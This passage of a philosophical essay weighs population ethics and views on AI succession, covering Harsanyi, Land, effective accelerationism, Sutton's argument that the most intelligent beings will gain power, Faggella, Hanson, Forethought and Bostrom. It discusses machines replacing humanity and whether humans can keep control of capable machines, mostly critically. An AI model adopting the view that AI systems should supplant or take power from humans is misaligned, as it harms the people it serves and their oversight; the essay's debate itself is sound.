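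B might still interest a historian more than A. It could contain thousands of kinds of mind, with rivalries, ruins and great works, while the inhabitants of A lived much the same pleasant life. A comment on *Population ethics and the value of variety* treats variety as a possible correction to the usual ways of counting welfare, though one that is more subjective than choosing between totals and averages. The welfare figures already include any benefit that comes from variety making life more interesting for the inhabitants. Any other value variety has would not improve the lives of the 900 billion inhabitants at −2.

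### Whose lives the judge would live

The judge has to decide which lives go into the sequence or the lottery. Suppose the 900 billion unhappy beings in B are machines, and the judge leaves them out because he thinks only humans count. B then has an average of 20 and a total of 2,000 billion, so it beats A on both tests, even though no one in B is better off.

MacAskill's version covers only human lives, so a judge who lived those lives would experience farming as a farmer but never as a chicken. People slaughter roughly 200 million chickens each day, according to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill could include the chickens, but he would first have to decide that they were sentient.

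Harsanyi's 1955 paper also gives an argument that doesn't use a lottery. It assumes that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. If judgements about risk also follow expected utility theory, moral value must be a sum of individual utilities. But the sum may be weighted, so it could count a king's utility ten times as heavily as a servant's. To rule this out, we must also assume that it makes no difference who has which level of welfare.

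Both tests also need an account of what makes a life go well. Forethought raises the possibility that people will design digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy their servitude, which might still be bad. Harsanyi's observer wouldn't complain either, because he would take on a servant's tastes along with its place. Someone who thinks only enjoyment matters will accept this, but someone who also values freedom or friendship will want to count what the servant lacks.

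### Whether whatever wins deserves to

Some people think the only test a successor to humanity must pass is whether it succeeds. The British philosopher Nick Land defended an extreme form of this view in his 2015 blog post *Hell-Baked*. He argued that nature has built everything of value through merciless selection, so anyone who wants to restrain selection wants to keep its products while ending the process that made them.

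Land is right about much of the past, because eyes, hands and minds arose through countless early deaths. But people can now make some valuable things in other ways. Engineers can design a better hearing aid, for example, without letting deaf people die. Selection also produced tapeworms, so Land needs a standard for calling some of its products valuable and not others.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that developed on social media in 2022, reached a similar position from physics. Its founders, writing as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, claimed that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture and use ever more energy. They wanted to follow this "will of the universe" and had no special allegiance to biological life. But the universe has no will as far as anyone knows, and using energy quickly does not make something good, since a wildfire does that too. The founders also hoped to carry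 consciousness to the stars, which is a more attractive aim but does not follow from thermodynamics.

People often group the Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton with these writers, but his position is more moderate. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, gave a talk called *AI Succession* in 2023 and returned to the subject in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued in four steps:

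1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that machines or machine-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He encouraged people to be proud of this and suggested that we could choose to see the machines as our offspring. He did not claim that power proves moral worth, and he said he would like change to be voluntary rather than imposed.

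If the four steps are correct, they show who will have power, but not whether the successors will be conscious or have good lives, so they can't show that we should be proud. The last step is also less certain than it looks. A brilliant surgeon may work for a less clever hospital owner who has money and legal authority. Humans might keep similar control over capable machines if good values can direct those machines, as Christiano's assumption allows.

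In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggested why such views might spread. People who work on AI, or watch it advance, may find its dangers painful to think about. Believing that the end of humanity would be noble, or at least inevitable, eases this discomfort, so the belief may spread whether or not it is true. This explanation applies natural selection to opinions. It gives believers a reason to re-examine their view, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

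### Successors whose lives go well

A more plausible view is that we should welcome successors if their lives will be good. Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, calls for a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future, and he requires it to be conscious. He held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025.

Harsanyi's observer gives a good reason to agree that species is unimportant. Since he might be anyone in a future world, he cares what each life would be like. Whether someone has neurons or silicon chips matters to him only if it affects what their life is like. Most parents would also be glad to hear that their distant descendants would be happier, wiser and kinder than people are now, even if they looked very strange.

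But we might be wrong about whether the successors feel anything. A machine that has learned from human writing can describe the pleasure of a warm bath without having felt it. Suppose a billion people at +8 could be replaced by 10 billion machines, which would also be at +8 if conscious and at zero if not. The expected total is higher with the machines if the probability that they are conscious is above 10 per cent. At 11 per cent, anyone who simply maximised the expected total would choose the machines and accept an 89 per cent chance of a world in which nobody is conscious.

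The example also leaves open how the machines would replace the billion people. The people might choose to have fewer children, or they might be killed. The calculation would include the years of life lost to killing, but enough happy machines could still outweigh that loss. Someone who welcomes good successors therefore needs a separate rule about what the successors or their makers may do to existing people.

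### Keeping human values and attachments

In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and kindly aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. He thought that if some people took the aliens' side, the rest of us could reasonably ask them whose side they were on. G. A. Cohen similarly argued that people have reason to preserve an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with a slightly better one. Parents don't want to exchange their child for a happier one, and they aren't mistaken about welfare when they refuse.

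This applies most naturally to our attachments to particular things, such as our families, languages and home towns. People might protect these without controlling the whole future. If human communities kept the Earth and machines settled a thousand other planets, most of what we are attached to could continue.

A person might instead want human *values* to continue everywhere, so that any future mind would care about love, humour and fairness. This is a much more demanding standard, and it is harder to defend because people disagree about which values are the human ones. If the rulers of 1700 could have fixed their values permanently, they would probably have kept slavery. Our descendants may be just as glad that we couldn't fix ours. But not every change in values is an improvement. Abolishing slavery was an improvement because enslaved people stopped suffering a terrible wrong, while a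 change that merely made societies more competitive might not be.

### Letting competition change what people value

Hanson is more relaxed about such changes. He feels grateful to be alive in a world where he often gets what he wants, and he accepts that competition will go on changing his descendants, including their values. He imagines people who become so used to communicating by text that they rarely talk aloud, and who still enjoy art, though music becomes a minority taste. He doesn't think this would be terrible enough to justify taking enormous risks to prevent it.

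Hanson's case depends largely on the alternative. To stop values from changing, somebody would have to govern the whole world, and he fears that a single system without rivals would decay, destroy itself or refuse to let people settle distant places. Competition has operated for about four billion years, and brains have existed for at least half a billion of them. He believes that animals with brains have had lives worth living on average.

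That last belief is very uncertain, since nobody has measured the balance of happiness and suffering in wild animals. The loss of music is also a mild example, given Hanson's prediction that our descendants will come to value reproduction directly and abstractly. Such descendants might get exactly what they wanted and have no friends. Hanson could reply that they wouldn't miss having friends, but someone who designed servants to be content could defend that design in the same way.

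Hanson's objection to world government remains serious. It is weaker against modest restraints, such as a law against creating minds that suffer, because such a law could still let most tastes change.

### How small the target is

Even people who want successors to have the best possible lives may disagree about which lives those are. This is the subject of "Better Futures", the 2025 series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*. The preceding essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, argued that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. Forethought compares trying to reach such a future to sailing to a small, distant island, which the ship may still reach if its instruments work and enough of the crew want to go.

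A rare outcome can be easy to reach when some process steers towards it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers found some, and wings evolved in animals more than once. Selection would produce the best future for conscious beings, as it produced wings, only if each step towards that future also helped somebody to multiply. Otherwise people would have to pursue that future deliberately.

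Almost everyone now values health and wealth, but this doesn't show that people agree on which future to aim for, because health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose. One person may think that only pleasure makes a life good, and another that getting what one wants does, yet both will build hospitals. With much greater technical power, the first might create minds in constant bliss with hardly any wants, which the second would regard as a waste.

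Present agreement may also be partly insincere. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People also have not thought about ethics for very long, and their views may move further apart as they think more. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres can end up at most 20 metres apart, but after 100 miles they may be 200 miles apart. Advanced AI could correct people's factual mistakes, but they might still develop their ethical views in different directions or choose advisers who did.

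Optimists can point to moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery and better treatment of women. Forethought answers that we judge past values by modern ones, so we should expect history to seem to have moved in the right direction. Liberal values may also have spread because they helped industrial societies prosper. If so, they could lose their advantage if human labour no longer had economic value. Much past progress also came from people who protested and went on strike on their own behalf, which isn't possible for chickens or for people who will exist only if we create them.

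MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, assuming that humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of some of these considerations, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 after further analysis. The main hope in the essay is that people who partly agree will trade. For example, one group might care mostly about having many happy lives and another about keeping a few old forests wild. Each could get most of what it wanted if the first group left the forests alone and the second supported the happy lives elsewhere.

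Such estimates compare the future with the best one possible, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose the best achievable world has a total welfare of 4,000 billion. World B, with 900 billion unhappy inhabitants, reaches 5 per cent of that. World A reaches only 0.2 per cent, although everyone in it has a good life. By this measure A is a nearly complete failure, yet it would be a much better place to be born than B. More possible futures are therefore good to live in than are close to the best, and people who disagree about the ideal could still agree to avoid lives with welfare below zero.

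### When nothing needs doing

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from a world in which technology has solved the practical problems and people govern themselves well. People there have all the time they want, and the difficulty is finding something worth doing. In his earlier scenario of endless drudgery, by contrast, competition left conscious workers no time to play.

If machines did all the paid work, people could still exercise, study and bring up children. But with more advanced technology, a drug could keep them fit without exercise, an implant could teach them mathematics, and a robot might comfort a crying child better than its father. People could still do these things, but they would lose one of the usual reasons for doing them, which is that the benefits depend on it.

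Bostrom thinks a good deal would be left. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences of beauty or understanding, and do things for their own sake. Someone who wanted a challenge could adopt an artificial purpose, as golfers do when they use clubs to get the ball into the hole, though carrying it there would be easier. Other purposes would come from ties between people. If a woman had promised her grandmother that she would play a certain piece at the funeral, she would have to play it herself to keep the promise, even if a machine could play it more accurately.

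A sceptic may find this unconvincing, because a climber who can call a rescue drone at any moment takes no real risk. Some people also value their work mainly because others would be worse off without it, and they would lose something in Bostrom's utopia, although it is hard to wish for diseases to continue so that doctors can feel needed. Many people enjoy retirement, chess and gardening without thinking that the world depends on them.

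Our present nature may be a greater obstacle. If Rayo and Becker are right, our satisfaction evolved to fade, so people with everything they need could still become restless. Bostrom's utopians could change this in themselves. A bored woman could take a drug that made her content to sit in a chair for the rest of her life, or she could put up with the boredom until it drove her to learn the cello.
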